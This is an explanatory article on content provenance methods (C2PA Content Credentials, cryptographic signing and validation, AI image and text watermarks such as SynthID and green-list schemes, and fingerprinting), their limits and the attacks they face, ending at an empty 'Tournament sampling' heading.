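# Content provenance standards and how well they withstand attack

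## What can a signature, a watermark or a fingerprint show about where content came from?

Content provenance is the history of a piece of media: who or what made it, when, and how it changed afterwards. Since 2019, technology companies and news organisations have been building ways to record that history so that others can check it. Cameras and editing programs can attach a signed record to a file, under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). AI image generators can add a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself that software can read but people usually cannot see. A third method, fingerprinting, searches a database for near-copies of a file and adds nothing to the file itself.

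Checking where an image came from does not establish whether the event it shows took place. After protests in France on 17 October 2026, social media users shared an image of an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters, who had supposedly robbed them of their clothes. Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, reported that AI detection tools had identified the image as synthetic. Someone who saw it in a feed could have looked for a signed record in the file, run a watermark detector or searched for earlier copies, but none of these checks would have settled whether rioters robbed an elderly couple in Paris that night. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) treats the picture as fake but the incident as unconfirmed.

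### Provenance and authenticity

Authenticity here means that content truthfully shows what it appears to show. Provenance alone does not establish this. If actors had staged the Paris robbery and a photographer had taken the picture with a camera that signs its images, the record would contain the correct device and time, and every check would pass, even though no robbery took place.

In a paper answering its critics, C2PA (2025) acknowledges that its records, called Content Credentials, involve no judgement about whether the provenance data are "true". A successful check means that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its signer is on a known list. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, agree that C2PA's purpose was never to determine authenticity, but they complain that its advocates have sometimes overstated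 what it delivers in promotional material and public statements.

A signature can still help viewers decide whether to trust content. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, notes that trust in signed content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A viewer who cannot judge a photograph of a distant riot may well have a view about the news agency that signed it, and the signature makes it harder for an impostor to use the agency's name.

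"Real or fake" is often too coarse a question. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a partly filmed, partly generated video with a new soundtrack that reaches a newsroom after several reposts. They propose judging each method by the one bounded claim it can support, and treating origin, factual truth, attribution and permission as separate questions. A valid record can support a claim about the video's chain of custody without establishing that the event in it took place.

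### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a text message or a feature film. The same input always gives the same output, but changing a single bit gives an output that looks unrelated. There are 2^256 possible outputs, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If a photograph has the same hash on Friday as it had on Monday, it is for all practical purposes the same file, bit for bit. Saving the photograph again at slightly lower quality gives a completely different hash, even if no viewer could see the change. A hash also doesn't show who computed it, and anyone who alters the picture can hash the altered version.

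A public-key signature supplies that missing link to a person or device. The signer's software generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a photograph, the software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone who has the photograph, the signature and the public key can run a check, which passes only if the photograph is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. A passing check therefore shows that whoever controlled the private key signed these exact bytes, but not that this was the rightful owner or that the owner was honest.

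A public key is just a long number, so a person checking a signature also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a small file that links a public key to a name, such as a camera maker's or a software company's, and gives the dates between which that link is valid. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, as do web browsers and signed PDF documents.

Anyone can write a certificate in anyone's name, so certificates need signatures of their own. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks an applicant's identity and then signs the certificate with its own key. A higher authority may have signed that authority's certificate, and so on up a chain. When a browser opens a secure website, it follows the chain until it reaches an authority on a list that came with the software, and it warns the user if it finds none. A validator, the software that checks a Content Credential, does the same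 with C2PA's trust list. C2PA maintains its own list instead of using the browsers' lists because it wants to control who can issue credentials. If a thief gets hold of a private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, declaring it no longer valid.

The comparison with browsers also illustrates the limits. A valid website certificate shows that the user has reached the bank's real site, but not that the bank's advertised interest rate is good.

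### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Cameras write metadata such as the date and the lens into their files, in formats like Exif, but anybody can edit it. A Content Credential is similar metadata, but it is signed and includes a hash that ties it to the file, so a validator can detect later changes. It can record the capture device, the edits and any use of AI. However, it is stored alongside the image's pixels rather than in them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove it.

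An encoder embeds a watermark by slightly changing the content's pixels or sound, and a matching detector looks for the pattern those changes leave. A watermark can hold much less information, often just a flag or an identifying number, but it stays in the pixels when they are copied. In July 2026 a picture spread on Reddit and X that purported to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. The fact-checking site Snopes found in it a SynthID watermark, Google's mark for AI-generated content. *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the mark had survived screenshots across several platforms. The picture carried the mark only because the maker of the generator takes part in the scheme. Young and colleagues also stress that detection is probabilistic,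 so a detector will sometimes miss a mark and sometimes report one that is not there. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are easier to notice but much easier to remove or fake.

A fingerprint is a "soft" hash. Unlike SHA-256, it is designed to give the same or similar outputs for pictures that look alike, for instance by using a coarse, shrunken version of the image. A service stores the fingerprints of known items and compares new files with them. Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds known child abuse images this way, and Google's Content ID finds copyrighted material. Two different pictures can share a fingerprint, by accident or because an attacker arranged it, so a person should check a match before anyone acts on it. For that reason, Young and colleagues rule out fingerprints as a basis for high-confidence results, though they value them in forensic work. The C2PA standard also uses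 both watermarks and fingerprints as "soft bindings", which can be used to find a file's Content Credential after it has been separated from the file.

| Method | Where the signal sits | What survives a screenshot | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (Content Credential) | In the file, beside the picture or sound | Nothing: the screenshot is a new file without the record | The holder of a trusted signing key made these assertions, and the parts of the file under the hash have not changed since | No record: nobody attached one, or it came off on the way. A record that fails its check: the file or record changed, or the signer is not on the trust list |
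| Watermark | In the pixels or the sound | Often the whole mark, though damage can make it unreadable | A participating system probably generated or edited at least part of the content | The detector found no mark it supports. The content may be real, or come from another generator, or have lost its mark |
| Fingerprint | In a database, outside the file | Usually enough of the picture for a match | The database holds something that looks very similar | The database holds no near-copy, or the picture has changed too much to match |

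A screenshot is only one of the changes a picture may go through on its way to a viewer. Jia and colleagues suggest measuring durability over the whole route, as the probability that a signal readable at the start is still readable after the transformations the file is likely to meet. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal should survive nine such transformations in ten. Durability depends on the route as much as the method, so a watermark that does well on one platform may do badly on another.

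An AI watermark does not prove that the scene in an image was invented, even when the detector is right. In late 2026, a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father turned out to contain an AI watermark. According to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), the watermark was there because somebody had digitally altered parts of the picture to protect the family's privacy.

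Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the tool, which suggests that something was wrong with it. The detector may still have been right about some of the images, because some photo apps retouch pictures with AI without the user noticing.

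Fact-checkers tend to treat a watermark as one piece of evidence among several. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) cited visual glitches in the image as well as a SynthID watermark. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026), about a fabricated picture of the German chancellor with Jeffrey Epstein, cited a watermark in the earliest versions, along with visible case and document numbers that matched nothing in the US Justice Department's published records.

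Negative results are even weaker evidence. When Google opened its SynthID Detector to the general public on 7 October 2026, 中央社's *Google開放AI浮水印偵測 查不到就是真照片？* (2026), which a Taiwanese technology company wrote for a news agency's release service, warned that a photograph isn't necessarily real just because no watermark is found. How much a negative result shows depends on the share of AI-made pictures that the detector catches. For example, if half of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and a detector finds a mark in 40% of those and in none of the real photographs, it flags 200 pictures. Of the remaining 800, 300 are AI-made, so a picture without a detected mark still has a 37.5% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% before the test. If the detector caught 99% of the AI-made pictures, that chance would fall to about 1%.

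*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that deterring people from removing credentials would require treating content without them as suspicious. That is reasonable only if nearly all content, real and synthetic, starts with a credential and the sites that host it preserve that credential, and the web is far from meeting these conditions.

AI-based detectors are a different kind of tool, though news reports often group them with watermark readers. They estimate from the content alone, without an embedded signal, whether it resembles the synthetic material in their training data. The estimate can fail when a new generator comes along. Jia and colleagues treat a detector's result as a reason to look closer, not as proof of source or authorship.

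### How the C2PA standard came about

C2PA grew out of two earlier projects. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019, which emphasized attribution for people who make images. The BBC and Microsoft worked on Project Origin, which aimed to let audiences confirm that a news report had not been altered since its publisher released it. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA to merge the two into one technical standard, and C2PA published its first specification that December. In it, C2PA wrote that creators had no secure way to attach information such as authorship to their work, and that misattributed or out-of-context content spreads quickly online.

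Products came slowly. The first consumer camera to sign its pictures, the Leica M11-P, came out in October 2023. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification established an official trust list in January 2024, and in 2025 C2PA publicly launched its Conformance Program, which certifies products and certificate authorities. Version 2.5 of the specification appeared in October 2026.

Over those years the standard, which began as a way for honest publishers to vouch for their own work, also became a way for AI companies to disclose that content is synthetic. C2PA is opt-in, so both uses depend on people choosing to keep the credential attached. A news agency that wants recognition for its photograph has good reason to do so, but somebody passing off a generated picture as news has every reason to remove it.

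### What attackers want

Young and colleagues sort attacks on these methods by their aim, and removal is the simplest. An attacker removes a credential or watermark, or changes the content enough that its fingerprint no longer matches, to use the material freely or to leave people unsure where it came from. If the attacker targets a genuine recording, the person it embarrasses can more easily dismiss it as fake.

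Forging a signal means making content appear to come from somebody who did not make it, or making it test as something it is not. Microsoft's researchers call it a "reversal attack" when real content is made to test as AI-generated, or AI-generated content as real. An attacker forging a signed record is more likely to sign false assertions with a stolen key, or with a certificate that has a misleading name, than to break the cryptography, which seldom happens.

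An attacker may also want two signals to disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that one image can carry both a valid credential that presents it as human work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated, with each passing its own check.

Finally, an attacker may overload the service that checks the signals, without altering the signals themselves. Young and colleagues suggest that this could be the first step in a time-sensitive disinformation campaign, since a service restored a day later is of little use to people who have already had to decide what to believe.

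## How does a Content Credential work, from signing to checking?

Anyone who wants to forge or alter a signed record has to get past several layers of hashes and signatures. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a demonstration on 4 May 2026 with a camera that signs its images. She crops it in an editing program that supports the C2PA standard, and a newspaper puts it on its website. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets the rules for the records that build up along the way. The details here come from version 2.3, of December 2025. C2PA has since published versions 2.4 and 2.5, which may differ on some points.

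### What the camera signs

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera's software writes a set of assertions, each a statement about the picture. One records that a camera created the image. Others might hold the time and the lens, or a thumbnail.

A standard record must state whether the file was newly created or opened from an earlier one. It must also contain exactly one hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the record to the file's exact bytes. Without the hard binding, somebody could take a genuine record from one photograph and attach it to another. A validator rejects a record that has none or more than one.

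The software then writes the claim, which lists the address and hash of every assertion and names the software itself. It signs the claim with the camera's private key to produce the claim signature, and stores the camera's certificate alongside it. The assertions, the claim and the claim signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. The camera puts the manifest into the manifest store, a container in the JPEG file that can also hold later manifests.

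The signature therefore covers the picture only indirectly. The picture's bytes determine the hard binding, the hard binding's hash goes into the claim, and the camera signs the claim. If someone changed the recorded time from two o'clock to three, they would also have to change that assertion's hash in the claim, and the signature would no longer match.

The signer vouches for only some of the manifest's contents. The claim lists assertions as either "created", which C2PA attributes to the signer, or "gathered", which came from somewhere else, such as a caption that the photographer typed in. The signature protects both kinds from later changes. If the file's ordinary Exif metadata include a GPS position, the hard binding may cover that too, so the position can pass every check. But the signer is responsible for its accuracy only if the camera has also copied it into a created assertion.

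### Why the hash skips part of the file

In a JPEG, the manifest store sits inside the file, ahead of the image data. The hard binding uses a hash that leaves out part of the file, called an exclusion range, because writing a hash of the entire file into the file would change the file and therefore its hash. The hard binding records where the range starts and how long it is, and the software hashes the rest.

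The manifest's final size is not known until the software signs it, and a longer manifest would push the image data further down the file, so the software works in two passes. It first reserves space with padding, then fills in the positions, the hash and the signature, trimming the padding so that nothing moves. For JPEGs, C2PA now prefers a variant in which the software hashes the file's segments separately and marks the segment containing the manifest store as excluded.

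Since version 2.2 (May 2025), the simpler byte-range method can also leave ordinary metadata out of the hash, presumably so that a newsroom can add keywords without breaking the binding. C2PA still advises signers to include metadata in the hash where they can. Validators report these extra exclusions as information, not as failures.

Somebody could change the bytes that the hash skips without being noticed. C2PA warns of this and tells validators to reject a file if the manifest store's exclusion range contains anything but the store and its padding. Outside researchers have still found weaknesses in the design.

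### The crop and the newspaper

The editing program begins by acting as a validator and running the full set of checks on the camera's manifest. Once the photographer has cropped the picture, the camera's hard binding no longer matches the file. The program keeps the camera's manifest anyway and adds a second one, with a new hard binding for the cropped file and a signature made with the program's own key. An ingredient assertion in the new manifest points back to the old one. In simplified form, the manifest store now looks like this:

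```
MANIFEST STORE

  Manifest 1 (camera)
    Assertions
      Action:        created by a camera
      Metadata:      4 May 2026, 14:02; lens
      Thumbnail:     small copy of the full picture
      Hard binding:  hash of the original file,
                     minus the exclusion range
    Claim:           name of the camera software;
                     address and hash of each assertion
    Claim signature: camera's signature over the claim;
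                     certificate; timestamp

  Manifest 2 (editing program, active)
    Assertions
      Ingredient:    parent is Manifest 1;
                     hash of Manifest 1;
                     hash of Manifest 1's claim signature;
                     result of checking Manifest 1
      Actions:       opened the parent; cropped it
      Hard binding:  hash of the cropped file,
                     minus the exclusion range
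    Claim:           name of the editing program;
                     address and hash of each assertion
    Claim signature: program's signature over the claim;
                     certificate; timestamp
```

The last manifest in the store is the active one, and it describes the file as it now stands.

The ingredient assertion holds two hashes of the earlier record because somebody may later want to remove part of it. The camera's thumbnail, for example, still shows any bystander whom the photographer cropped out. The specification lets a later program redact such an assertion if the new claim records the removal. Redaction changes the hash of the camera's whole manifest but not the hash of its claim signature, so a validator can check the signature's hash instead. Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hard binding. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a human rights organisation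 that receives footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it.

The file no longer contains the uncropped picture, so nobody who receives the cropped version can recheck the camera's hard binding. They can check that the camera signed some picture on 4 May, but they have to rely on the editing program for the claim that the cropped picture came from it. The program checked the original file on opening it and recorded the result. If the program was faulty or designed to deceive, the thumbnail is almost the only thing left to compare.

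The chain may also have gaps. If the photographer had cropped the picture in a program without C2PA support and then opened it in one with support, no assertion would record the crop. C2PA holds that whoever signs next "implicitly attests" to the change, and that people can still trust the file if they trust that signer. In practice, trust in the file therefore depends heavily on the last program to sign it.

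If the newspaper publishes the cropped file unchanged, its software can add an update manifest. The update manifest points to the editing program's manifest and may record that the newspaper published the picture, but it has no hard binding because the picture has not changed. A validator follows the pointer back to the nearest standard manifest and uses the hard binding there. The update manifest makes the manifest store larger, so the validator lengthens the exclusion range to match.

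However, many websites resize or recompress pictures. This changes the image data, so an update manifest would not be enough. The newspaper's software would have to make a third full manifest, with a new hash and the cropped version as its ingredient.

### What a validator checks

A reader who downloads the picture can open it in a validator. The software looks for a manifest store inside the file and, if it finds none, checks any web address that the file or the server gives for one. If it finds two stores in a JPEG, it treats the file as if it had none.

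C2PA lists the phases of validation "in no particular order" but fixes the order of some steps. For example, the validator must look for a valid timestamp, then compare the certificate with the trust list, and then check the signature itself. The table follows this order and shows what happens if somebody changes one pixel of the published picture but leaves the manifest store in place.

| Check | If it passes | If it fails | After one changed pixel |
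|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The manifest has a single claim with the required fields | Rejection, for instance as "claim.malformed" | Pass |
| Timestamp | The validator judges the certificate as of the stamped time | The validator ignores the stamp and uses today's date | Pass |
| Certificate against the trust list | "signingCredential.trusted" | "signingCredential.untrusted" | Pass |
| Claim signature | "claimSignature.validated" | "claimSignature.mismatch" | Pass |
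| Certificate's dates and revocation | "claimSignature.insideValidity", and no sign of revocation | "claimSignature.outsideValidity" or "signingCredential.ocsp.revoked" | Pass |
| Assertions and ingredients | Each hash matches the one in the claim | "assertion.hashedURI.mismatch" | Pass |
| Hard binding | "assertion.dataHash.match" | "assertion.dataHash.mismatch" | **Fail** |

Only the last check tests the picture itself. If it fails, the validator rejects the manifest and returns the same code whether somebody swapped a face or just saved the picture again at lower quality. The code does not show how much has changed, or where. C2PA notes that the validator also cannot distinguish an altered picture from an unaltered one with the wrong manifest attached. An app should then either not display the record or display it with a warning that the signer is not responsible for it.

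A manifest can be graded Well-Formed, Valid or Trusted. A Well-Formed manifest has the right structure. A Valid one also has a correct signature from a certificate that was in date and that the validator has not found to be revoked. A Trusted one is Valid, and its signer's certificate leads back to the trust list. The photograph counts as a Valid asset if the hard binding matches and the active manifest is at least Valid.

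A hobbyist whose certificate comes from an authority not on the list should therefore be able to produce a manifest that is Valid but not Trusted. But under the rules for checking signatures, the validator must reject a claim from an untrusted signer before checking the signature itself, which seems to rule out that grade. Two validators might reasonably treat the hobbyist's picture differently.

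A validator may have to ask the certificate authority online whether a certificate has been revoked, and the query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is looking at. C2PA therefore makes the query optional, and a validator that skips it reports this as information rather than as a pass or a failure. If the file contains no revocation data either, a manifest signed with a revoked certificate can still come out as Trusted.

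### What happens when the certificate expires

Suppose the camera's certificate expires on 31 December 2026 and a historian checks the original photograph in 2036. If the manifest has no timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate is valid in 2036 and rejects the record because it has expired. It cannot distinguish a signature made in May 2026 from one made in 2035 with an old key.

A trusted timestamp solves this problem. After signing, the camera sends a hash computed from its signature to a Time Stamping Authority, a separate service with its own key and certificate. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and sends the result back. It never receives the photograph. In 2036, the validator looks up the authority on a separate C2PA trust list, then checks the camera's certificate as of May 2026, before it expired.

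The authority's own certificate may also have expired by then. C2PA still accepts the stamp if the certificate was in date when the authority issued the stamp, and calls this "a special type of trust" that it extends to nobody else. It does not require anyone to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked, so it relies on the authorities to keep their keys safe.

The time stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain time, not that the photographer took the picture then. If the camera has no internet connection at the demonstration, the newsroom can get a stamp that evening and add it in an update manifest, but that stamp proves only that the signature existed by that evening. The camera can also sign a time from its own clock, but a validator doesn't use that time to decide whether the certificate was within its validity period.

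A signature is harder to validate after its certificate has been revoked than after the certificate has expired. If a thief steals the camera's key in August and the certificate authority revokes the certificate in September, the photographer will want to show that the thief did not sign her picture from May. To help her do so, the manifest should contain both a timestamp and a signed statement from the certificate authority, saved at the time of signing, that the certificate was still valid. The specification recommends that signing software collect both but requires neither.

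### The trust list and the Conformance Program

Since version 2.0, C2PA's trust list has covered certificates issued to hardware and software, not to people. In the example, the signers are the camera, the editing program and the newspaper's publishing system. The photographer can add her name through an extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group, which is separate from C2PA. According to C2PA, people can also use other trust lists, such as one from the news-industry standards body IPTC, or keep a personal list of signers they know.

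An authority's entry on a validator's list can have an end date. The validator rejects anything signed under that authority after the end date, but still accepts signatures with earlier timestamps.

C2PA uses its Conformance Program to decide which products and certificate authorities go on its lists. The program covers generator products, which create Content Credentials, validator products, which check them, and certificate authorities (Content Authenticity Initiative, *C2PA conformance program*). A camera maker signs a legal agreement with C2PA and describes how its product creates and stores keys and guards against misuse. Once the program's staff accept the application, the camera goes on a public list of conforming products, and an authority on the trust list can issue it certificates.

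Each product also has an assurance level, which indicates how confident others can be that the claims it signs reflect its intended behavior. A camera that stores its key in a protected chip should rank above an app that keeps its key in an ordinary file. There are currently two levels. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible and Level 2 as requiring stricter controls, including hardware-backed ones.

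The certificate contains the level, so a validator can read it from any signed file. A copy of a product may have a lower level than the product's maximum, for example because an app is running on an older phone.

The programme's design has four assurance levels, but only two were in the interim release planned for the second quarter of 2025, according to November 2025 slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project. The slides also listed "self-assertion" as part of that release, which suggests that C2PA at first relied largely on what companies reported about their own products. Even the highest level would be evidence only about the device and its software, not about the scene in front of the lens.

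Before the programme existed, validators used an interim trust list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verify tool known certificate list* set out a timetable under which C2PA accepted new certificates until 31 December 2025 and froze the list the next day. Certificates already on the list work until they expire. Pictures signed with one of these certificates before it expired stay valid under the older rules, but C2PA warns that tools may flag them as relying on older trust roots.

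During the changeover, a validator may check both the interim and official lists, but the Content Authenticity Initiative requires it to show which one a signer is on. In January 2026, C2PA's public checking site, Verify, was still using the interim list. So a picture from a camera whose certificate was only on that list could pass on Verify but be marked untrusted by a newer validator that checked only the official list, even though nobody had altered the file.

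### What C2PA does and does not promise

C2PA's central promise is that people can detect changes to the file and to the record. The hash does not cover the exclusion range, so C2PA slightly overstates this promise when it writes in its explainer that any alteration, "however insignificant", would break the match between the two.

A Content Credential does not guarantee the quality of what a signer records, and C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data are "good" or "bad".

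C2PA defines the "authenticity" in its name as a property of content whose provenance data and hard bindings people can verify cryptographically. This is much narrower than the everyday sense of showing what really happened. The explainer also describes apps marking verified content with a badge to signal that it is "authentic and intact". A reader who doesn't know the definition could easily think the badge means the picture is true.

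The standard does not prevent people from removing provenance metadata, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. A validator reports an error if someone changes one pixel and leaves the manifest store in place, but not if they delete the whole store, because it then has no hash to compare and no signature to check. The photograph then looks the same as one that was never signed, unless a soft binding, such as a watermark, leads back to a stored copy of the manifest.

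## How are watermarks put into generated images, audio and text?

A watermark is part of the content itself, unlike a manifest store, so software has to add it by altering the picture, sound or text in ways people won't notice.

### Five requirements in conflict

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's requirements for the watermark in Google's AI-generated pictures. The mark should be invisible. A detector should still find it after someone crops, compresses or filters the picture, and should almost never report it in an unmarked picture. The mark should be able to carry a message, called the payload, such as a number identifying the model that made the picture. It should also be hard for outsiders to remove the mark or forge it on other content.

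A stronger pattern survives more editing and can hold more bits, but it is easier to see. Training a detector to withstand deliberate manipulation also tends to make it less accurate or to require a more visible mark. For text, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) evaluated existing methods against four criteria drawn from EU law and found none that met them all.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many errors at scale. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's tools were handling more than one million checks a day in October 2026. If nearly all the files were unmarked, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false positives a day, and a rate of 0.1% about 1,000.

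Longer payloads are more likely to be misread. SynthID-O, the version of Google's image watermark offered to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. If a detector read each bit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 136 right only about 25% of the time. Designers therefore use some bits for redundancy, which leaves fewer for the message.

### Marking a picture after the generator has finished

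Most methods that mark finished pictures use two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. Engineers train them together:

1. The encoder takes a picture and returns a nearly identical one.
2. Software distorts the result at random, for example by cropping it or changing the brightness.
3. The decoder examines distorted pictures, some marked and some not, and guesses which are which.
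4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping the encoder's changes below a set limit.

Training chooses an encoder f and a decoder g to minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here x is a picture, τ is a random distortion, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, with +1 meaning "marked" and −1 "unmarked". The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. A larger ε gives a more robust but more visible mark.

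Some systems detect the mark by reading the payload and comparing it with the expected one. Nemecek and colleagues used Meta's Pixel Seal, which embeds 256 bits, and counted a picture as marked if at least 192 of them (75%) were correct. An unmarked picture should match about 128 by chance. If the bits behaved like fair coin flips, 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above that and would almost never happen by chance. But Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits usually don't behave this way, so they measure false positives on large sets of real pictures instead.

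### Marking the starting noise or the weights

Other methods make the mark part of the generation process. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Tree-Ring, which marks that starting noise. The software takes the Fourier transform of the noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves, and writes a secret pattern into some of the waves. It then converts the result back into noise, from which the model generates a picture as usual. To check a picture, a detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the noise it came from, then compares the waves in that noise with the secret pattern. This takes a lot of computing and requires access to the generative model.

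Stable Signature builds the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a final network expands into pixels. The developers retrain this network so that every picture it produces contains the same string of bits. Anyone who downloads the model cannot easily turn the watermark off. This matters for open models, because people who run them on their own computers could skip a separate watermarking step.

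Google chose to mark finished pictures, mainly so that a single watermark could cover all its current and future generators. Marks in the noise or weights are specific to one model, so each new version could need its own detector. Marking finished pictures takes extra time, and the encoder slightly changes every picture. Some methods that work during generation provably cause no loss of quality, although Gowal and colleagues say they can make the pictures less varied, which is very hard to test for.

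### SynthID's design and scale

Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. To test whether the mark was visible, the developers compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. Outside raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. Logos, black-and-white photographs and nearly uniform pictures were hard to mark invisibly, and the system can leave them unmarked.

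SynthID-O's developers chose 30 everyday changes that the mark should survive, including rotations, compression and photo filters. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked pictures under worst-case transformations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37%. These figures come from Google DeepMind's own tests of the partner version, and Google's public detector has no published accuracy rates.

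The decoder gives each picture a score. Google sets the detection threshold by scoring marked and unmarked examples, and the system can decline to answer when the score is unclear. To make forgery harder, the developers trained the encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so a mark copied onto another picture should not work. They say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They can improve the decoder at any time but cannot change the marks in pictures already in circulation, so a weakness in an old encoder may last for years.

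SynthID marks audio by changing the recording's frequency components. The public detector reports only whether an image has a mark, but for audio and video it also shows which segments have one. Software can mark audio and video while the model is still generating them, but it can mark an image only after the image is finished.

By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. Rijo reports over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by 19 May 2026, and Constantin reports over 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio by 7 October. That is an average of more than 500 million newly marked images and videos a day between those two dates, compared with about one million checks. Gowal and colleagues had expected detectors to run far more often than encoders because websites would check most of what they hosted. The one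 million covers only checks in Google Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, but it suggests that people rarely check individual files. OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao also use SynthID, and Google says its detector will support Apple "soon".

### Green lists for text

Text watermarks influence how a language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

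In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published an early method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* explains it plainly. Before the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. For example, after "the weather was", "pleasant" might be green and "nice" red, so the model would write "pleasant" a little more often than it otherwise would. The lists change with the context, so a reader sees no pattern.

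A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without using the language model. Its test is:

```
z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))
```

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance, and z is how many standard deviations g is above that number.

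Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is about 4.9. If somebody rewrites part of the passage and the count falls to 65, z falls to about 2.4. The table also includes an unedited 50-token passage. The last two columns give exact binomial probabilities, because the usual bell-curve approximation makes false positives look rarer than they are.

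| Passage | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text | False accusations per 100,000 unmarked passages with this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, as generated | 50 | 80 | 4.9 | About 1 in 450,000 | Probably none |
| 200 tokens, partly rewritten | 50 | 65 | 2.4 | About 1 in 100 | About 1,000 |
| 50 tokens, as generated | 12.5 | 20 | 2.4 | About 1 in 70 | About 1,400 |

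A university that acted only on scores of 4.9 or more would probably accuse nobody wrongly in 100,000 honest essays of this length, but it would miss the rewritten passage. Lowering the cut-off to 2.4 would catch that passage, but the university would then wrongly accuse about 1,000 students. According to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, even a 1% false-positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education.

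A correctly detected watermark may not be evidence of cheating. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, notes that a person's own writing can carry a mark if they had the AI model Claude edit it.

### Why one key can be worse than another

These probabilities are averages over all possible keys, but a company normally uses the same key for everything. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a company using one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

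The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, usually on 10,000 unmarked passages or images per dataset. They set the tests to an advertised false-positive rate of 1% and called a key bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. For the green-list watermark, about 10% of keys were bad on ordinary web text and on computer code, and 14.7% on the worst dataset. The version they tested uses only the preceding token to choose the lists. Common words such as "the" come before many others, so a key that happens to make common word pairs green will make a lot of human writing look marked.

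Using four preceding tokens removed the bad keys on the web text but not on code. It also makes the mark easier to lose, because changing one word then affects the lists for the next four.

Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cut-off. For a target of 1%, they would flag only text whose result has a probability of 0.0025% or less under the standard calculation. With this cut-off, none of the keys they tested was bad. The share of marked text that the green-list detector caught fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for passages of 1,000 tokens, but it fell more for shorter passages.

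### Tournament sampling

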